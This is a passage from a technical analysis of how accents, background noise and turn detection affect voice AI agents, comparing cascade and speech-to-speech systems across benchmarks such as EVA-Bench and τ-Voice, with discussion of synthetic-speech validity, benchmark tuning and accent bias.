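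Voice Code Bench doesn't vary accent or noise, so it can't show which recogniser would lose more values in a noisy place. In EVA-Bench, the cascade with Parakeet was much more robust than the one with Whisper, but the two cascades also used different language models, and the recogniser versions may differ from those in Voice Code Bench.

A low word error rate can also result from tuning to a public test. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open recognisers on VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches whose official transcripts contain many mistakes, such as leaving out the "thank you" that speakers say before "Mr President". The six recognisers with the lowest error rates, 5.4% to 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of the mistakes the researchers had identified. Those with error rates of 6.5% or more reproduced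 at most 10%.

When a generic synthetic voice read the same words, many of the tuned recognisers transcribed them correctly. They could therefore recognise the words, but had learned to match the test's mistakes when the audio resembled its recordings. Noise stopped some recognisers from doing this. Their error rates in noise would then rise partly because they no longer matched the mistakes, which would make them look less robust than they are on ordinary calls.

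To make such tuning harder, the Open ASR Leaderboard now includes private recordings of scripted and conversational English in several accents, according to Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026). When these were added, the leaderboard's default average still used only public recordings.

### Collecting values over several turns

*τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested how well agents collect exact values by talking to the caller. Most of its 200 short calls were meant only to obtain one missing value. It tested only speech-to-speech models: GPT-Realtime-2 at two reasoning settings, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live and Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0. The results therefore show how well these models understand speech and correct mistakes, not how well a cascade's recogniser performs.

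Each task has three versions. One uses ordinary audio, another adds 10 dB background noise, bursts of sound, lost audio and muffling, and the third adds interruptions and restarts. An agent passes a task only if it records the exact value in all three versions. A text agent passed all 200 tasks, while the voice agents passed 14% to 41%.

Ray and Barres don't report a separate score for noise, but repeated runs of one agent give an idea of its effect. GPT-Realtime-2, instructed to follow a fixed checking procedure, completed about 150 of the 200 tasks in any one ordinary run. It completed the same 103 tasks in all three ordinary runs. When the noisy version and the version with interruptions replaced two of those runs, the number completed in all three fell to 77. Noise and interruptions together therefore lowered the count by about 26 tasks, less than the drop of about 47 from requiring success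 in three ordinary runs instead of one.

#### Differences between callers' voices

The five callers have the same first names as the voices in τ-Voice's accent condition. Without the fixed procedure, the gap between an agent's scores with its best and worst caller voices in ordinary audio was 27 points for GPT-Realtime-2 at its higher reasoning setting, 28 for Gemini and 15 for Grok.

Chance could explain much of this. If the calls were split evenly, each of the five voices had 40. An agent that succeeds half the time would then show an average gap of about 18 percentage points between its best and worst voices, even if all five were equally easy. Only Gemini's results differed significantly across the voices after correction (p = 0.040).

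With the agents' results combined, Mildred's voice was significantly easier than Priya's, Mamadou's and Arjun's, but not significantly easier than Wei's. Mildred's description in τ-Voice specified no accent, so this pattern is consistent with an accent effect, but the voices also differ in other ways.

#### Checking and correcting

The agents initially got a value wrong in 42% to 69% of cases. They checked more often when a value was difficult or unfamiliar, but none checked more often with the voice it had most trouble with, and only Grok checked more often in noise. When an agent checked a wrong value, it ended up with the right one only 24% to 37% of the time.

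Agents corrected 35% of initially wrong values when they both read the value back and asked for the spelling, 24% to 26% when they did only one, and 10% when they did neither. The agents chose when to check, so checking may not have caused the whole difference.

The test of the fixed procedure is stronger evidence, because Ray and Barres ran the same tasks with and without it. The procedure was for agents to get the spelling or read the value back, correct any errors and ask for confirmation. With it, the share of tasks passed in all three versions rose to between 37% and 54%, and calls took 21 to 28 seconds longer.

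Without it, agents passed 60% of tasks involving dates and 47% of those involving phone numbers, but only 8% of those involving email addresses and 2% of those involving medicines. A date has few possible forms, so an agent can rule out many mishearings, while almost any string of letters could be an email address.

### Synthetic and recorded accents

In VoiceBench, real speakers' accents caused larger losses than synthetic ones. Studies from 2025 and 2026 that compare synthetic with recorded speech have found errors in both directions:

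| Study | Speech | Change in word error rate when synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Tay and colleagues | English-speaking children | −18.0 points |
| Tuncer and colleagues | Turkish, cloned by VoxCPM2 | −10.2 points |
| Tuncer and colleagues | Turkish, stock XTTS voices | −5.7 points |
| Tuncer and colleagues | Turkish, stock Chatterbox voice, second collection | +4.5 points |
| *Scalable Controllable Accented TTS* | Accented speech from the study's own synthesisers | +6.0 to +11.1 points |

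The largest difference comes from Tay and colleagues' comparison of real children and synthetic child voices reading the same texts. Whisper's error rate was 21.7% for the real children and 3.7% for the synthetic voices, which had childlike pitch but lacked the children's hesitations and unsteady pronunciation.

Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Twins*, made synthetic copies of 507 Turkish recordings and ran the originals and the copies through the same recognisers. They also calculated how many randomly chosen real recordings would estimate a recogniser's true error rate as accurately as each synthetic set. The set made with stock XTTS voices was as accurate as 9 real recordings. The best set, which combined clones of the speakers' voices with the background noise and sound quality of the original recordings, matched 122 (95% confidence interval 49 to 239).

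Synthetic speech was better for ranking recognisers than for measuring their error rates. On the main Turkish collection, six recognisers ranked in the same order on Chatterbox's speech as on the real recordings, but on the second collection the order differed. None of this work varied the accent.

In *Scalable Controllable Accented TTS* (2025), Whisper made more errors on speech from the paper's own accent synthesisers than on real recordings. Those synthesisers may have exaggerated the accents or mispronounced words. On speech from CosyVoice2, another synthesiser in the comparison, Whisper's error rate was 7.1%, the same as on the recordings.

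EVA-Bench calculates a robustness gap by subtracting the score with one synthetic voice from the score with another. A bias in synthetic speech cancels out if it affects both voices equally, but distorts the gap if it affects accented voices more.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech*, found signs of one. They used ElevenLabs and two other services to clone the voices of 20 Mandarin speakers with strong regional accents and 20 with standard accents. The 67 listeners found the clones easier to understand than the originals, and the improvement was larger for the accented speakers. Yang and colleagues suggest that cloning weakened the accents. If recognisers respond as these listeners did, tests with synthetic callers would understate the loss from an accent. But EVA-Bench uses ready-made voices and τ-Voice uses voices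 designed from written descriptions, so the effect may not apply to them.

*Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* notes that speech generators also often produce a different accent from the one in the recording they are meant to copy. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) recommends raters who know the accent, because other listeners may be unable to tell a faithful imitation from a fault in the synthesiser. A synthetic accent that native speakers find realistic, as in EVA-Bench's informal check, can still be easier to transcribe than a real one.

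Tuncer and colleagues recommend comparing any synthetic test set with a small set of real recordings. For EVA-Bench, French speakers could record a sample of the caller's lines, including the codes and names. If the recognisers missed more key entities on these recordings than on the synthetic French voice, the published accent losses for cascades would probably be too small.

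## Why the architectures may fail differently

In EVA-Bench, accents and noise reduced task completion far more for the average cascade than for the average speech-to-speech model, but the cascades with the Scribe and Parakeet recognisers lost only slightly more than the speech-to-speech average. There are three plausible explanations. A transcript may leave out sounds that an end-to-end model can still use. Some agents may be better trained to recognise speech than others, whatever their architecture. Or agents may fail calls because they misjudge when the caller has finished speaking. No study has varied these causes one at a time, so attributing a loss to any of them is still an inference. The second explanation fits the comparisons best, though turn-detection errors probably add to the weaker cascades' losses.

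### Sounds missing from the transcript

Suppose an espresso machine hisses over the third character of the booking code K7D2M9X4TB, and the recogniser outputs "B" instead of "D". When the booking system finds no match, a cascade's language model has no record of which character was unclear. If each of the ten characters has two sound-alikes, there are 20 possible single-character corrections. A speech-to-speech model still has the audio, so in principle it can return to the unclear sound and try "D". This advantage should be largest when the audio is ambiguous and something else in the conversation suggests the right answer.

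Tests with matched language models offer some support. In Jung and Choi's Korean test, the speech model lost clearly less than the cascade only at −10 dB. With spoken commands at 15 dB, the default noise level in EVA-Bench, the losses of the two larger matched systems differed by about 2 points at most. That difference seems too small to explain the gap in EVA-Bench, where noise lowered scores by 10 points for cascades and 4 for speech-to-speech models, but small differences compound over a call. If one agent gets each detail right 97% of the time and another 95%, the first gets eight details in a row right in 78% of calls and the second in 66%.

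The exceptions are harder to explain this way. The Scribe and Parakeet cascades work from transcripts, yet the French accent lowered their scores by only 0.1 and 3.3 points. The Gemini hybrid in EVA-Bench and xAI's service in τ-Voice take in audio, yet accented voices lowered their scores by 15 and 18 points. Access to audio is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness. One reason may be that models make little use of the extra information. When Billa removed pitch and loudness from a speech model, its accuracy fell by only a few points, even on emotion and sarcasm.

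### The quality of the listening component

Every agent has a listening component, either a recogniser or a speech encoder. If that component was trained on few French speakers of English, it will pass wrong words or a misleading representation to the language model. If this explanation is right, agents with the same listening component should have similar performance losses even if their language models differ. Two comparisons within EVA-Bench are relevant to this prediction.

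#### Two cascades with the same recogniser

Two cascades use Deepgram's Nova-3 recogniser, one with GPT-5.4 and the other with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows how many points of task completion each lost, and roughly what share of its clean score that was:

| Condition | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accent | 14.4 (24%) | 12.1 (26%) |
| Noise | 19.9 (33%) | 18.7 (40%) |
| Accent and noise | 31.4 (52%) | 31.3 (67%) |

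The losses in points are very similar, which suggests that they come from something the two cascades share. Chance could hide a modest difference, though. Let v be the variance between repeated calls with the same scenario. With five clean calls and three perturbed calls for each of 90 scenarios, a loss has a standard error of about:

√(v · (1/5 + 1/3) / 90)

For the four systems that Bogavelli and colleagues analysed, v is between 0.09 and 0.15, so each system's loss has a standard error of 2.4 to 3 points. The difference between two systems' losses has a standard error of about 4 points.

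The shares in brackets suggest that the language model plays some role. If recognition errors had made the same share of otherwise successful calls fail in both cascades, the one with GPT-5.4 would have lost about 1.3 times as many points as the other, because it started with more successes. With accent and noise together, it lost no more points than the other, so GPT-5.4 may have kept some calls from failing by asking again or working out what the caller meant.

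The two cascades also share Pipecat and its default turn detector, so the recogniser isn't the only possible cause of their similar losses. The Parakeet cascade uses the same framework and detector but lost only 6.2 points with accent and noise. Pipecat's defaults therefore don't always lead to large losses, although the Parakeet cascade also has a different language model.

#### One language model with transcripts and with audio

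Gemini-3-Flash appears in two systems. In the Scribe cascade it reads transcripts, and in the hybrid it hears the caller.

| Loss of task completion (points) | Scribe transcripts | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Accent | 0.1 | 15.2 |
| Noise | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Accent and noise | 4.5 | 10.4 |

The most likely explanation is that Scribe handles this French-accented voice better than Gemini-3-Flash's own audio processing does. The hybrid's score for conversation progression, which falls when an agent repeats itself or forgets details, also dropped by 0.15 with the accent but by only 0.03 in noise. That would be consistent with an agent that kept mishearing the accented caller and asking again.

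Like the Ink-whisper cascade, the hybrid handled noise but not the accent. The training data for a recogniser or encoder may include many noisy recordings but few recordings of speakers with that accent.

Several other differences could have produced the gap. The Scribe cascade ran on ElevenLabs' platform and the hybrid on Pipecat, so their turn detectors and synthesisers differed. Bogavelli and colleagues also ran Gemini with minimal reasoning in the cascade and at its default reasoning setting in the hybrid, although extra reasoning would more likely have helped the hybrid than harmed it. Only the cascade's prompt included a warning about transcription errors.

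Scribe may also be unusually good at transcribing the voices used in the calls, because ElevenLabs makes both. It got almost every key entity right in clean calls, more than 19 percentage points ahead of Parakeet, the next best. But an older version of Scribe also had the lowest error rate of seven recognisers on Tay and colleagues' recordings of real accented speakers, so the shared vendor is unlikely to be the whole reason. Repeating the calls with another company's voices would show how much it matters.

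### Turn detection in noise

An agent can hear every word and still lose the call if it doesn't notice that the caller has finished. Noise can cause this in any architecture, because almost all the agents in these tests rely on a detector to decide when to reply. Bogavelli and colleagues list the default for each framework, from which the likely effects of noise follow:

| Systems in EVA-Bench | How the agent decides | What noise could do |
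|---|---|---|
| Six cascades and both hybrids, on Pipecat | A turn starts when a detector registers speech or a transcript arrives, and an AI model judges when it ends | A bang, or a word that the recogniser invents, starts a false turn. Chatter makes a finished turn seem unfinished. |
| Scribe cascade, on ElevenLabs' platform | "Eagerness" to reply stays at normal, and the agent takes its turn after 15 seconds of silence | The same errors are possible, but the 15-second rule may rescue a call after a missed turn. |
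| GPT-Realtime models | The turn ends after a set period of silence | Chatter breaks up the silence and delays the reply. A loud sound starts a false turn. |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | Google's automatic voice activity detection | Chatter or a loud sound could cause similar errors. |

OpenAI's sample settings end a caller's turn after 500 milliseconds of silence. If a voice from the next table crossed the detector's threshold every 400 milliseconds, the count would keep restarting and the agent would keep waiting after the caller had finished. GPT-Live has no separate detector, so the model itself has to distinguish café noise from a caller who is still talking.

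#### Agents that fell silent

The best evidence for this explanation comes from clean calls that ended because the agent stopped responding. Bogavelli and colleagues counted such calls among each system's 1,065 clean calls and checked what the caller had said last. A short turn has fewer than five words, such as "Yes, that's correct".

| System | Clean calls ended by silence | Of these, after a short turn | Task loss with accent and noise (points) |
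|---|---|---|---|
| Ink-whisper + Haiku-4.5 | 395 | 63% | 18.3 |
| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4 | 381 | 68% | 31.4 |
| Whisper + Qwen3.5-27B | 300 | 62% | 22.8 |
| Cohere + Gemma-4-26B | 241 | 56% | 14.6 |
| Ultravox-Realtime | 149 | 6% | 9.0 |
| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4-mini | 117 | 52% | 31.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash hybrid | 112 | 30% | 10.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 52 | 2% | 2.2 |
| GPT-Realtime-mini | 32 | 0% | 3.2 |
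| Scribe + Gemini-3-Flash | 28 | 0% | 4.5 |
| Parakeet + Gemma-4-31B | 27 | 19% | 6.2 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 15 | 0% | 9.2 |

The five cascades whose silences mostly followed short turns also lost the most tasks. Each lost at least 14.6 points with accent and noise, while no other system lost more than 10.4. The cascade with Nova-3 and GPT-5.4 fell silent after a short turn in about 260 calls, nearly a quarter of the total. An agent that often misses a clear "yes" may well miss it more often when chatter covers part of the word.

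These stalled calls also made cascades look worse at logging callers in. The Ink-whisper cascade logged in 65% of callers overall but 86% of those whose calls finished properly. For Nova-3 with GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 85% to 94%, level with GPT-Realtime-1.5. The calls that finished may have been easier, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of the silences.

The counts cover only clean calls, so they can't show how much more often agents fell silent with accent or noise. They also don't prove that the detector was at fault, because a recogniser that returns no text for "yes" leaves the language model with nothing to answer. Tay and colleagues found that recognisers make many more errors on very short clips. The language model or the synthesiser must also matter, because the two Nova-3 cascades share a detector and a recogniser, yet one fell silent 381 times and the other 117.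 The two cascades with the most silences both use Cartesia's Sonic 3 synthesiser, which may be a coincidence.

#### Poor timing with few lost tasks

Other results suggest that poor timing often does little harm to the task. Noise lowered the turn-taking score by 0.16 for both the Parakeet cascade and Nova-3 with GPT-5.4, but it lowered task completion by 5.9 points for the first and 19.9 points for the second. With accent and noise, the Cohere cascade's task completion fell by 14.6 points although its turn-taking score didn't change.

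Sierra found a similar pattern in the 91 failed τ-Voice calls it examined. The agent's first critical error was missing speech or falling silent in 5 calls and mishearing in 26. However, all 91 calls went to speech-to-speech services, which also rarely fell silent in EVA-Bench.

*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) compares frameworks more closely. The researchers' company, Veris AI, used simulated callers to phone eleven voice agents about bank cards, with three calls for each of 100 scenarios. Three of the agents used GPT-4.1-mini, an ElevenLabs synthesiser and a recogniser from the Nova-3 family. The researchers also aimed to make each treat about 800 milliseconds of silence as the end of a turn.

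| Framework | Tasks completed | Agent interruptions per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Pipecat | 71.0% | 17 |
| LiveKit | 70.3% | 7 |
| Vapi | 69.3% | 54 |

Vapi's agent interrupted callers nearly eight times as often as LiveKit's but completed almost as many tasks. Some callers had accents, but Meyer and colleagues didn't measure the effect of accents or noise. Their task also requires fewer exact details than EVA-Bench's, and an interruption may matter more when the caller is partway through a ten-character code.

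### Why τ-Voice found larger accent losses

EVA-Bench's French accent left the average task completion of speech-to-speech models almost unchanged, while τ-Voice's accented voices lowered it by 10 points. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | EVA-Bench | τ-Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-Realtime-1.5, GPT-Realtime-mini, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | GPT-Realtime-1.5, Gemini Live 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok voice agent |
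| Accented voices | A French-accented man and woman | Bengali, Sichuan, French and Maharashtrian accents, and an elderly woman with no accent specified |
| Delivery | Different voice, same caller instructions | Pace, mood and apparent distance also vary |
| Telephone audio | In clean and accented calls | In clean and accented calls |
| Tasks | 90 scenarios, with five clean and three accented calls each | 114 retail tasks, with two runs per condition (the accent scores come from one of them) |

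Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. xAI's service, which lost 18 points, wasn't in EVA-Bench. Google's models lost about one point in each experiment, though the experiments used different versions.

GPT-Realtime-1.5 was the only model tested in both EVA-Bench and τ-Voice. With accented voices, its score rose 4.1 points in EVA-Bench and fell 11.4 in τ-Voice, or 7.9 if the baseline is the average of τ-Voice's two clean runs. Using that average, the two results differ by 12 points. The standard error is about 2.4 points for the EVA-Bench figure and about 5.5 for the τ-Voice figure, which gives √(2.4² + 5.5²), or about 6 points, for the difference between them. A gap of at least twice its standard error, like this one, would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Chance could explain the gap, but a real difference is more likely.

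Telephone audio is an unlikely cause because both experiments used it for calls with and without accents. The voices are a more likely cause. τ-Voice includes four accents, any of which might be harder for OpenAI's model than EVA-Bench's French one, and its voices also differ in pace and clarity. Bogavelli and colleagues object that τ-Voice changes accent and persona together, but this applies mainly to how the callers sound. Sierra gave the persona descriptions to the speech synthesiser, while the program that writes the callers' words had the same instruction to be terse in every call.

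When an agent mishears a detail, EVA-Bench's airline callers spell it in the NATO alphabet, while τ-Voice's callers spell it in plain letters, as in "J, O, H, N". "G as in Golf" is much harder to confuse with J than a French-accented "G" on its own, so the same mishearing could cause more failed tasks in τ-Voice.

Neither experiment separates these causes for GPT-Realtime-1.5 or shows why the same set of voices hurt the performance of xAI's service so much more than that of Google's. Running all the models on both sets of voices, with the same tasks and the same way of spelling, would show whether the voices or the rest of the test made the difference.

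### Judging callers by their accent

A model that takes in audio may also detect the caller's accent and answer differently because of it, even if it recognizes every word correctly. A cascade's language model doesn't receive the audio, though a name, the caller's phrasing or a pattern of transcription errors might still reveal something about the speaker.

*VIBE* (2026) tests this with recordings of real people and open-ended tasks. Its bias score, nTVD, is based on total variation distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. In a check on recordings of 24 speakers with various first languages, the score averaged 8.25 when models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. The speech model DeSTA had the highest bias score on four of the five tasks. The models ranked similarly on a separate collection of accents (correlation 0.76), which suggests the bias is a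 fairly stable property of each model.

A caller may not notice the difference. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), LFM2-Audio's advice scored 0.59 points lower for helpfulness when the speaker had an Eastern European accent than when the speaker had a Southern British one. For Qwen3-Omni, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring accents was 0.14. Yet 88% of respectfulness comparisons were ties, so the models stayed polite while some of their advice became less useful. But when an AI judge picked the best and worst answers from small groups, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English.

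Questions with a fixed answer leave less room for such bias. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) reports accuracy between 78.75% and 80.50% for American, British and Indian voices in one set of results. Reversing the order of the answer options lowered accuracy by 1 to 5.25 points, more than most differences between the accents.

Each of EVA-Bench's tasks also has one correct outcome, so if its speech-to-speech models had often refused legitimate requests from French-accented callers, their task completion would have fallen. It barely fell on average. This is some reassurance about decisions with strict rules, but it leaves open whether an agent would explain options less fully to some callers, or offer them less when the policy allows discretion.

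### Swapping one component at a time

Meyer and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate some of these causes. Testers would vary the language model while keeping the framework, prompt, recogniser and synthesiser fixed, then swap each speech component in turn. Speech-to-speech models don't have the same separable parts, so the researchers suggest comparing versions from the same provider instead. They also propose a separate experiment that would vary accent, noise, packet loss and other audio features while keeping the task the same.

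Combining the two proposals would show which swaps change the robustness gap. Two further changes would make the test more informative. One is to give the same language model audio instead of a transcript. The other is to have the simulator signal exactly when the caller has finished, which removes the detector's errors at the end of a turn. The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Change | If missing sounds cause the loss | If poor hearing causes it | If turn detection causes it |
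|---|---|---|---|
| Better recogniser | The cascade still loses more than a matched speech model | The loss shrinks sharply | Little change, unless the detector depends on the transcript |
| Audio instead of a transcript | The loss shrinks, most of all in unclear audio | The loss may shrink or grow, depending on which component hears better | Little change with the same detector |
| Exact signal at the end of each turn | Little change | Little change | Much of the loss disappears |

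Changing only the language model would show how many misheard details a stronger model can recover, but it wouldn't distinguish between these explanations. The causes may also interact, for example when a recogniser misses "yes" and the detector then waits for more speech.

When Meyer and colleagues replaced all three models in the Pipecat agent with Nvidia's, task completion fell from 71.0% to 43.0%. In 33 of the 300 calls, the new synthesiser failed before the agent could greet the caller, but the gap was still 22.7 points among answered calls. Components clearly matter a great deal within one framework, but swapping all three at once can't show whether the recogniser or the language model caused the drop.

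A smaller experiment could test Gemini-3-Flash on Pipecat, first with Scribe's transcripts as input and then with audio. Testers could keep the synthesiser, reasoning setting and turn detector the same, and use caller voices from a company other than ElevenLabs. With EVA-Bench's 90 scenarios and the same number of calls, a 15-point difference in accent losses would be almost four times its standard error. A 5-point difference could easily be chance, so detecting effects that small would take more scenarios or more calls.
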